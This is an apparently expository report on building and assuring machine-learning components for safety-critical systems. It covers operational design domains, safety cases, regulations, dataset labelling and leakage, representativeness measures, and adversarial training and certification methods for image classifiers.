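Developers can reduce this dependence by building the monitor on different principles. Radar, for example, works much better in fog than cameras or laser scanners. A second neural network trained on the same images would be a poor choice because it would share the gaps and labelling errors in that data. The monitor also needs a target for false alarms, since unnecessary braking is also a hazard.

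In the hospital, the independent monitor is usually a person. A nurse may notice a patient whom the model has missed, but nurses who trust the alerts may check patients without alerts less often, which makes them less likely to catch the cases the model misses. EASA makes the general point that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and expects applicants to show that the human role is realistic.

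Developers can also change the conditions in which the system operates. If they exclude dense fog, the monitor in the example misses only 0.5 percent of pedestrians, and the model's target relaxes to one in 10,000. This works only if the car can tell when dense fog has formed and stop safely.

### Defining the operational design domain

An ODD begins as a list of parameters, each with a permitted range. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort these into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the surroundings, such as wind, temperature and rain. Operational parameters describe what the aircraft is doing, such as its altitude and speed. System health parameters specify whether the system must keep working with, say, a failed sensor. Where it matters, the list also records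 how often each value occurs.

For systems that use cameras, the operating limits also cover brightness, contrast and blur. The model receives an image of the weather, and the same rain can produce a clear or smeared image depending on the lens. A dirty lens can also blur the image on a dry day, so limits on rainfall alone would not keep blurred images from the model.

The model's ODD can be narrower than that of the system around it. Kaakai and colleagues describe a learned component for take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40 percent of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. Its designers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The surrounding component must then recognise take-offs below sea level and handle them another way. The speed limit might also be wrong, because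 heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The designers either meant to exclude these aircraft or overlooked a requirement that they will discover in service.

Separate ranges are not enough, because some combinations are dangerous even when each value is acceptable. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy and the relations between them the ontology. Suppose a car's ODD permits speeds up to 80 km/h, wet roads, and fog in which the car can detect obstacles only 25 metres ahead. Its stopping distance is

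d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a wet road, a car travelling at 80 km/h needs about 73 metres to stop. To stop within 25 metres, it must stay below about 44 km/h. The ODD therefore has to include the rule that d must not exceed the detection distance.

Some conditions are hard to express as numbers, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a ward where staff enter observations hours late. The team can define a named category with written examples, so that people classify the same case the same way. It can also choose a measurable substitute, such as the delay between an observation and its entry in the record, or exclude the condition.

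A condition that nobody thinks to include in the ODD is more dangerous. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that lie inside the stated ODD but would lie outside it if the ODD had one more parameter. In the chest X-ray study, for example, an ODD that listed only patients' ages and image resolution could have covered images from every hospital, even though the hospitals had different machines and patients.

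### Experts or recorded data

Experts usually write the ODD early in development. They can state what they intend, including conditions that nobody has recorded yet, but they may not know how the parameters depend on one another, especially when weather is involved. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from recorded operating states instead.

Their method treats each recorded state xᵢ as the centre of a smooth bump. The height of that bump at a new state x is

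αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²), summed over the parameters k

where wᵢₖ is the width of the bump along parameter k. The height is 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines all the bumps into one score:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some state, that state scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The team uses held-back recorded states to set the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of similar future states, such as 10 percent, will be wrongly excluded. If the team also has examples of states outside the limits, the algorithm narrows the bumps that contribute most to their scores until every such example has a low score.

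A simpler approach is to draw the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every record, but it can include gaps with no data. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on the vertical part of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, treating one region of the recorded states as forbidden. The hull wrongly included 54.7 percent of test points in that region. The new method included 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent when it was given the region's states as counterexamples.

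The team also tested its method against the known limits of ACAS X, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99 percent of the test states that the method accepted were inside the known limits. But it accepted only 59 percent of the vertical test states inside those limits, and 46 percent of the horizontal ones, because the records did not cover large parts of the ODD.

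Rejecting valid states is usually the safer error, but it could be a serious problem for collision avoidance. Routine flights contain few close encounters, so an ODD derived from them might exclude the emergencies the system is meant to handle. The method could also accept unsafe states, because, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, their ODD reflects where data are dense rather than which conditions are safe. For example, records of human driving include a lot of tailgating, which the method would place inside the limits. Christensen and colleagues have also not tested the method on shifted conditions or mislabelled records.

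They present it as a supplement to expert judgement, which seems right. Experts can set the intended limits and rule out conditions they know to be unsafe, and the records can show which parts of that ODD are supported by data. Where data are missing, the team can collect more or narrow the limits.

### The safety case and its critics

A safety case sets out the claims that must hold for the system to be safe enough, the evidence for each, and the argument that connects them. For the invented car, the main claim might be that, within its ODD, the car misses at most one pedestrian in 2 million. Four smaller claims support it:

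- The model misses at most one pedestrian in 20,000. The evidence is a separate test-set score for each kind of light and weather.
- The monitor catches at least 99 percent of the pedestrians the model misses. The evidence is a test of the monitor on the model's actual misses.
- The test encounters resemble those the car will meet. The evidence is a comparison with recordings from the streets where it will drive.
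- The car notices when it is leaving its ODD and stops safely. The evidence is a series of track trials, some in artificial fog.

The main figure is the product of the rates in the first two claims, 1/20,000 × 1/100, and the other two claims define when it applies. Laying the argument out this way helps a reviewer find its weakest part, which here is the claim about the monitor. That claim is hard to test because a good model produces few misses. Even if the monitor caught all of 30 misses, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

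The best-known objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports this objection. The aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

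Defenders reply that bias can affect any form of approval, including a fixed checklist, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make such challenges part of their method, Assurance 2.0. Authors must record the reasons they find to doubt each claim, which the method calls defeaters, and show how they have resolved them. In the car's safety case, one defeater would be that fog impairs both the camera and the laser scanner.

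Recording defeaters is an improvement, but it depends on someone thinking of them. Outside review can also miss errors, as the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case did. Reviewers need time, access to the raw evidence and a reason to look for faults. There is little controlled research on whether safety cases make systems safer, so both sides rely mostly on individual accidents and professional judgement.

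### What regulators require before release

Regulators of driverless cars have now adopted the safety case as their main tool. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, a plan for monitoring cars after release, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, they must also describe the ODD, including its roads, weather, lighting and traffic.

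The rules leave the failure target open. The UN describes the standard as matching or exceeding a competent human driver, but Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative said that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the safety case, safety management and monitoring. A manufacturer therefore has to choose its own failure target and persuade an authority that it is low enough. Two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same target. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that officials were still refining guidance on interpreting the rules in the autumn of 2026.

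Accounts of when the rules take effect also differ. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption. The automated summary above The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation No. 185, because countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation of that type. The Global Technical Regulation changes nothing in the United States by itself, and Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't adopt it into national law.

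In aviation, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Applicants must show how they selected and labelled their data, test the model's robustness, cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. EASA says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, which implies that the existing failure targets still apply to the aircraft's systems.

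The concept paper is still guidance, but EASA can already refer to the objectives in Issue 02 (March 2024) in individual certification projects. EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, on 3 June 2026. It took comments until 12 August and still lists the paper as "proposed". The formal rules would come through Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025 and which remains a proposal.

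The industry standard for learned components in aircraft has not been published either. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and its American counterpart SAE are writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December, and its supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

For medical devices in the United States, the closest equivalent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers submit a risk assessment, a description of their data and model, validation results and information on monitoring. It also recommends checking whether a device benefits demographic groups similarly. Manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The final version is on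 the B-list of the FDA's guidance plan, behind the agency's higher priorities.

The robustness duties in the EU's AI Act are legally binding but general. Under *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup systems. The article does not define "appropriate" or set any threshold. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

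Technical standards should make the duties more specific, but they are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The delay is one reason the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. These will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

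Of the three examples, only the hospital model is likely to face Article 15 directly. For aircraft, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the July amendment extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. The developers of a collision-avoidance network would therefore meet the requirements through EASA's rules, which are unfinished. The Act applies to cars in a similarly indirect way.

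## Building training and test data

Once developers set the operating limits, they can build data sets to match. A mistake in collecting, labelling or splitting the data can leave the test score unchanged or raise it, so developers have to look for each kind of mistake separately.

### Collecting

Developers first decide which data sources to use and how much to take from each. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe (2026) bases both decisions on the operational design domain (ODD). Developers describe the ODD in ordinary language, identify its dimensions, such as road type and weather, and list the plausible scenarios these allow. They then assign each existing recording to a scenario. They next collect recordings for scenarios that have too few, and they can drop recordings that fit no scenario. Rabe has not yet measured how dropping recordings affects a model's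 performance on public driving data. Developers should still keep the dropped recordings to test whether the car notices that it has left its ODD.

Cleaning the data can also introduce errors. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, warns about removing presumed outliers. A very steep descent in a flight record could be a sensor fault or an emergency, so a rule that deletes all such descents as faults also deletes the emergencies. Replacing missing values with the average of the recorded ones, another common step, can also distort the data. Hospital staff order some blood tests mainly for patients they are worried about, so the recorded average reflects sicker patients, and using it for untested patients makes healthy ones look ill.

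If developers clean the test data the same way, they won't see either problem in the test score. They are more likely to find them by counting the records from each site, month and device before and after every cleaning step.

### Labelling

The team decides who labels the data, what instructions they follow and how many people judge each case. The collision-avoidance network needs no human labeling because its table supplies the answers. A hospital team has to define sepsis and the hour it began, and moving that hour changes which alerts count as early. For the car, people draw boxes around objects and miss many of them.

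Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had workers relabel four public image collections, with at least 11 people judging each object. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Most of the additions were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and some were in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled. Only 961 of the missing objects were both clearly identifiable and at least 40 pixels high.

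The new labels changed the scores a great deal. Penquitt and colleagues used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels, scored 78.5 against KITTI's old labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes its categories from text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The team concludes that rankings stay largely stable. This fits their two collections of everyday photographs, but on the two collections of street scenes, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first (KITTI) and from fourth to second (Cityscapes).

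Labels can also be wrong in the same direction every time. A rotating laser scanner takes about a tenth of a second per turn, and a car on a motorway moves 3 metres in that time. If a worker fits a box to the car using points recorded late in the turn, the box lies ahead of where the car was at the label's timestamp. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated errors of up to 2.5 metres in ten sequences from each of three data sets. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and were larger at higher speeds.

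They then shifted the labels of a public test set at random by similar amounts. One detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop of about twice its 2.3-point lead over an earlier leading method. A consistent offset could do more harm, because a model trained on labels with the same offset would learn it and score well while misjudging where other cars are.

Label errors limit how small a failure rate a test can confirm. Suppose each label says yes or no, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the model's true error rate is r. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured error rate is

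r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

If 1 percent of the test labels are wrong, a model that errs once in 20,000 cases has a measured error rate of 1.005 percent. A model that errs ten times as often has a measured rate of 1.05 percent, so it is hard to tell the two apart from their test results.

Missing labels bias the result the other way, because a detector is not penalized for missing a pedestrian whom nobody labelled. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and workers fail to label 500 of them, mostly dark or distant figures. If the detector misses 1 percent of the labelled pedestrians and 30 percent of the unlabelled ones, its measured miss rate is 1 percent, but it has missed 245 people, or about 2.5 percent.

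Developers can find some of these errors by rechecking every case where the model and the label disagree. Penquitt and colleagues compared several automatic ways of deciding which disagreements to check first. Starting with the detector's most confident detections worked best, but even at its best setting on Cityscapes, this method found only 44 percent of the label errors, and 72 percent of the cases it flagged were false alarms. Rechecking disagreements can't reveal a pedestrian whom both the workers and the model overlooked. To find such errors, someone has to relabel a random sample from scratch, preferably without seeing suggested answers. When workers labelling kitchen objects saw a suggested category, the probability they gave it was about 17 points higher.

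### Splitting

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the model during training. The usual cause is a split that puts closely related records in both the training and test sets, such as two scans of one patient or two drives down one street. The model can then do well on the test by recognising the patient or the street.

| Split | What it keeps apart | What the score estimates | What can still leak |
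|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Single records | Performance on more records from the same patients, flights or streets | Near-copies of training records |
| Grouped | Whole patients, flights or streets | Performance on new ones in the same setting | Features common to the site, such as its equipment |
| By site | Hospitals, airports or cities | Performance at a new site | Patients who visited both hospitals |
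| By date | Earlier and later records | Performance after release | Patients and streets that appear again later |

Random splits are the easiest to make and the most likely to leak data between the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public collection of 3,064 brain-tumour scans from only 233 patients, about 13 each. If a random split puts 80 percent of the scans in the training set, the chance that none of a test patient's 12 other scans end up there is 0.2¹², or about 4 in a billion.

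*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measured how much better a model that detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings appears to perform when the same people are in both the training and test data. The AUC was 0.892 when recordings were divided at random, and 0.693 when all of a person's recordings were kept on the same side of the split. Guessing gives 0.5, so about half of the model's apparent skill disappeared. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because some of the test groups contained only one or two people without the disease.

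NAVSIM is a standard benchmark on which models plan a car's path from recorded sensor data, and 89.6 percent of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, made a new split that assigns whole districts to training, tuning or testing. They trained each model once on each split and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the version trained on the old split could have seen those places on other drives.

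The planner DiffusionDrive scored 87.45 out of 100 trained on the old split and 81.39 trained on the new one. The share of scenes in which it failed completely, for example by leaving the road, rose from 5.4 to 10.6 percent. A simple model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points, so differences in the training data explain little of the drop. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at spots that a training drive in the old split had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere, which is within the margin of error. Models trained on the old split also drew stretches of road that were not visible to any camera.

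Comparing each version's score on its own test set would have hidden most of this. DiffusionDrive scored 87.7 on the old test set and 85.6 on the new one, because the two sets contain different scenes. Löwens and colleagues had earlier found no drop when they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, but their test relied partly on computer-generated views. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes, two models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. They leave open whether memorised places also raise scores on generated views.

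Leakage rarely causes a visible fault. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists its signs as unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between categories, and cites a review that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. A more direct check is to search for matching patient numbers, locations and near-identical images across the training and test sets.

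The right split depends on the claim in the safety case. A car that will only drive on streets in its training data may benefit from memorizing them, at least until the roads change. A company that plans to expand to new cities needs a split by city. A split by date alone is not enough because it can put the same streets in both training and test data, as *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found in two widely used driving data sets. A developer who will sell a medical model to new hospitals should hold out whole hospitals and remove patients who appear in both training and test data.

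Making a split stricter by moving whole groups can change the mix of conditions. In the NAVSIM study, the share of training scenes from Singapore, the only one of the four cities where traffic drives on the left, rose from 6.1 to 9.4 percent. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes KITScenes, a driving data set whose developers kept test scenes at least 50 metres from the others and then checked that speeds, curves and stops were distributed alike in each set.

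Developers should also split the data before they compute anything from it. If they fill in missing values with an average over all patients, or choose the most predictive blood tests using all the records, data from the test patients has already influenced the model.

### Keeping the test set independent

For safety-related uses, EASA wants developers to allocate the test set independently, so that it shares no data points with the training and tuning sets. Taken literally, this would allow leakage, since two scans of the same brain are different data points. Under EASA's concept paper, developers write their own independence requirements, which should specify the unit whose data must not be split between sets, such as the patient, flight or street.

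EASA also states that if developers change the data or the training because of poor test results, that iteration "may invalidate the test data set" and require a new one. The developers have then used the old test set for tuning. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 12 test images of people with umbrellas, and the team adds umbrella images and retrains. A better score on those 12 images shows that the team fixed the failures it saw, but it is much weaker evidence about the detector's other failures, which a fresh test set might expose.

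If the team finds that a faulty program miscounted the results and corrects only that program, the test set is still valid. If anything about the test cases influenced the model, the safest course is to move the old test set into the tuning data and collect another. Collecting test sets is expensive when the important cases are rare, so a team can set aside several sealed sets at the start and have someone outside the team record each use.

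### Measuring representativeness

A data set is representative when conditions appear in it with the same frequency as expected in use. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this for each parameter of the ODD.

Developers first choose a target distribution, meaning how often each value should occur. They take it from real operating records if they can, and otherwise from simulations, a physical argument or expert judgement, in that order of preference, and they write down their reasons. For example, when two aircraft fly steady courses, the time until their closest approach falls at a constant rate. A recorder that samples at fixed intervals therefore captures every value about equally often, so the target distribution for this time is uniform.

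They then divide the parameter's range into bins. If P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) its share of the data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The measure is zero when the shares match, and it grows fastest when the data lack conditions that the target contains. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues replace a share of zero with one in a million. They also require every bin to contain data before they accept a parameter as representative.

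| Divergence | Rating | Meaning for the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Excellent | Strong evidence |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Good | Generally acceptable with reasons |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Moderate | Collect more of what is missing |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | Poor | Weakened |
| 0.50 or more | Fail | At risk |

Suppose the target for a car is half day and half night. A data set with 70 percent day and 30 percent night scores

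0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) = −0.168 + 0.255 ≈ 0.09

which counts as good. With 90 percent day and 10 percent night, the score is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51

which is a fail.

EASA's concept paper names a more familiar method, the chi-squared test. It compares the observed count in each bin, O, with the expected count, E, by adding up (O − E)²/E. For fixed proportions, this sum grows in proportion to the number of records, so in a large data set even a trivial mismatch becomes statistically significant. If the target is an even split between day and night but 50.1 percent of the records are from the day, the sum for 1,000 records is 0.004, far below the usual rejection limit of 3.84. For the 1.97 million records that Stefani and colleagues had, the sum is 7.9, and the test rejects the data. In their study, it rejected even a parameter that followed its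 target almost perfectly. The test also assumes that records are independent, but those from successive moments of one flight are closely related.

They therefore divide the sum by n and take the square root. The result, called Cramér's V, doesn't grow with the size of the data set. A parameter has to score well on both V and the divergence.

The thresholds for both measures are rules of thumb, which Stefani and colleagues present as engineering guidance. EASA sets no thresholds. The day-and-night example shows how loose they are, because the 70/30 data set counts as good by its divergence but fails by its V of 0.40.

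The result also depends on the target distribution. In a test on simulated aircraft encounters, the data failed on relative altitude, with a divergence of 1.04, although they filled about 90 percent of the bins. This was partly because the team had assumed a broad bell curve as the target, while realistic encounters concentrate near small differences in altitude. A failure can therefore mean that the target is wrong, but if the data have a real gap, changing the target to fit them would hide it.

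A data set can match every parameter separately without matching their combinations. For example, if half the recordings are from wet days and half are from dry nights, the divergence can be zero for both light and weather, even though the data set contains no rainy nights. Stefani and colleagues use a separate coverage check for combinations.

A representative test set also contains few of the cases that matter most for safety. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, argue for choosing test data likely to expose faults. In their method, developers pick a measure of data quality, add cases until the data reach the target value for that measure, check whether the model's score drops, and repeat with another measure. The scores of a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector both fell when tested this way. Such scores help developers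 find faults but don't estimate the failure rate in use, because the enlarged test sets deliberately overrepresent hard cases. Keeping a separate, representative test set for estimating that rate avoids confusing the two purposes.

### Synthetic data

Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic data, which they make by altering real records or generating new ones. The simplest method is to rotate, crop or mirror existing images. Simulators can produce rare or dangerous events, such as a child running into the road, and they supply exact labels because the program sets each object's position.

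Even simple alterations need care. A mirrored street scene shows traffic on the wrong side of the road, and a mirrored chest X-ray puts the heart on the right. If developers make altered copies before splitting the data, a rotated version of a test image can end up in the training set. A generator trained on the test images can also leak them into the training set.

EASA says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. As an exception, it allows test sets for surrogate models, which imitate another model, to come entirely from a high-fidelity original. The collision-avoidance network is a surrogate model.

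For the hospital model and the car, synthetic data cannot establish how often an event occurs in use, because the developers chose its frequency in the data. Synthetic data also cannot establish that a model will work with real sensors and patients unless someone has separately shown that the generator is realistic enough. Penquitt and colleagues found a similar gap in methods for finding label errors, which performed well on errors that researchers had inserted but poorly on those that human workers had made.

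Synthetic data also vary only in the ways their makers thought to include. The simulations that Stefani and colleagues reused produced 1.97 million records for vertical collision avoidance, but only one of the two aircraft manoeuvred. The team set the climb rate of the other aircraft, the intruder, to zero in the ODD to match the data, so checking the data against that ODD could not reveal that climbing intruders were missing.

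## Training against worst-case changes to an input

Better data makes a model more accurate on inputs that resemble the data, but a tiny change to an input, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, can still change its answer. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. With images, the change is often too small for a person to see.

A linear model is enough to explain the effect. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs, Σ wᵢxᵢ, and the sign of the score decides the class. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each input with a negative one. The score then moves by

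ε Σ |wᵢ|

Images store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so researchers often set ε to 8/255, or eight levels. With 1,000 input values and weights of size 0.01, the worst-case change moves the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.31. An image with a score of −0.2 would change class, although no single value moved by more than about 3 percent of its range.

If each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.01. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable in the same way because much of their behaviour is close to linear. They calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects the loss, and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raised the loss.

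With a large ε of 0.25, this one step made a network misread 89.4 percent of handwritten digits. Training the same kind of network on such examples cut the error rate to 17.9 percent. Training it on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86 to 90 percent. A team therefore learns little about the worst case if it adds random noise to its test images and sees no loss of accuracy.

### Adversarial training

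Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those that move no pixel by more than 8/255. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it.

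Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step of the attack is

x_new = Π( x_old + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_old, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π returns any pixel that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at level 100 and may move by eight levels, so it has to stay between 92 and 108. After several steps it has reached 107. The gradient indicates that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, and the step size is 2, so the pixel moves to 109 and Π brings it back to 108. The program does this for all pixels at once, recalculates the gradient and repeats. After perhaps ten steps, it calculates the loss on the altered image and changes the weights to reduce that loss. Each update then costs about 11 times as much as in ordinary training.

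Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images to see whether it finds changes close to the worst. The final losses were nearly the same, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, classified 46 percent of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images.

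PGD can still miss a real failure. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points failed to make a network misclassify a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

### Why weak attacks made defences look strong

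An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients are useless, even when damaging inputs exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel before the network receives it. A slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow, but the network itself may be as fragile as before.

This problem, known as gradient masking, turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. When a defence contained a step like rounding, the attack ran the whole system normally but calculated the gradient as if that step were a smooth function. When a defence used randomness,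 the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial training was one of the two approaches that did not depend on masking.

Signs of masking include a one-step attack doing better than an attack with many steps, and random search finding failures that PGD misses. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound, although other researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual list of signs doesn't cover every case.

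Even where gradients are usable, poor settings can weaken an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified a fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss as two common causes. The gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero as the network's probability p for the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its decisions, but it makes p round to 1, so the gradient disappears.

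The AutoAttack test suite runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the developers of a defence cannot choose weak ones. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer, and the fourth uses random search, which needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail.

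Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involved no randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 points lower. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4 percent to zero. Against that model, the PGD version with the standard loss left 89 percent of images correctly classified, while the version with the new loss left none. The robust accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47 to 44 percent.

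Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, since an attack designed for one particular defence may do better. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that later work found masked gradients under some settings even in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a very high robust accuracy of 76.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a randomised network without adversarial training, measured with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. But Croce and Hein checked nine earlier results for randomised defences, and seven fell by more than 10 points. A safety team should wait until outsiders have tried to break the new defence before relying on it.

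### Certified training with interval bounds

Certified training replaces the search for a bad input with a calculation that covers every permitted input. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input value and calculates a range for every later value in the network.

As an example, a network has two inputs, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, each of which may change by up to 0.15. It calculates u = max(0, a − b) and v = max(0, a + b), and chooses the correct class if the margin v − u is positive. When ranges are combined in a weighted sum, the new centre is the weighted sum of the old centres, and the new radius is the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

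| Value | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| a − b | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| u, after replacing negatives with 0 | | | 0 to 0.5 |
| a + b, which equals v | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| v − u | | | 0.2 to 1.3 |

The margin is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so no permitted change can alter the answer. The true minimum margin is 0.5. The calculation gives a lower figure because it combines the smallest v, which requires a = 0.45, with the largest u, which requires a = 0.75. If each input may change by 0.25 instead, the calculated minimum is −0.2 and the true one is 0.3. The method then fails to certify a safe input, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

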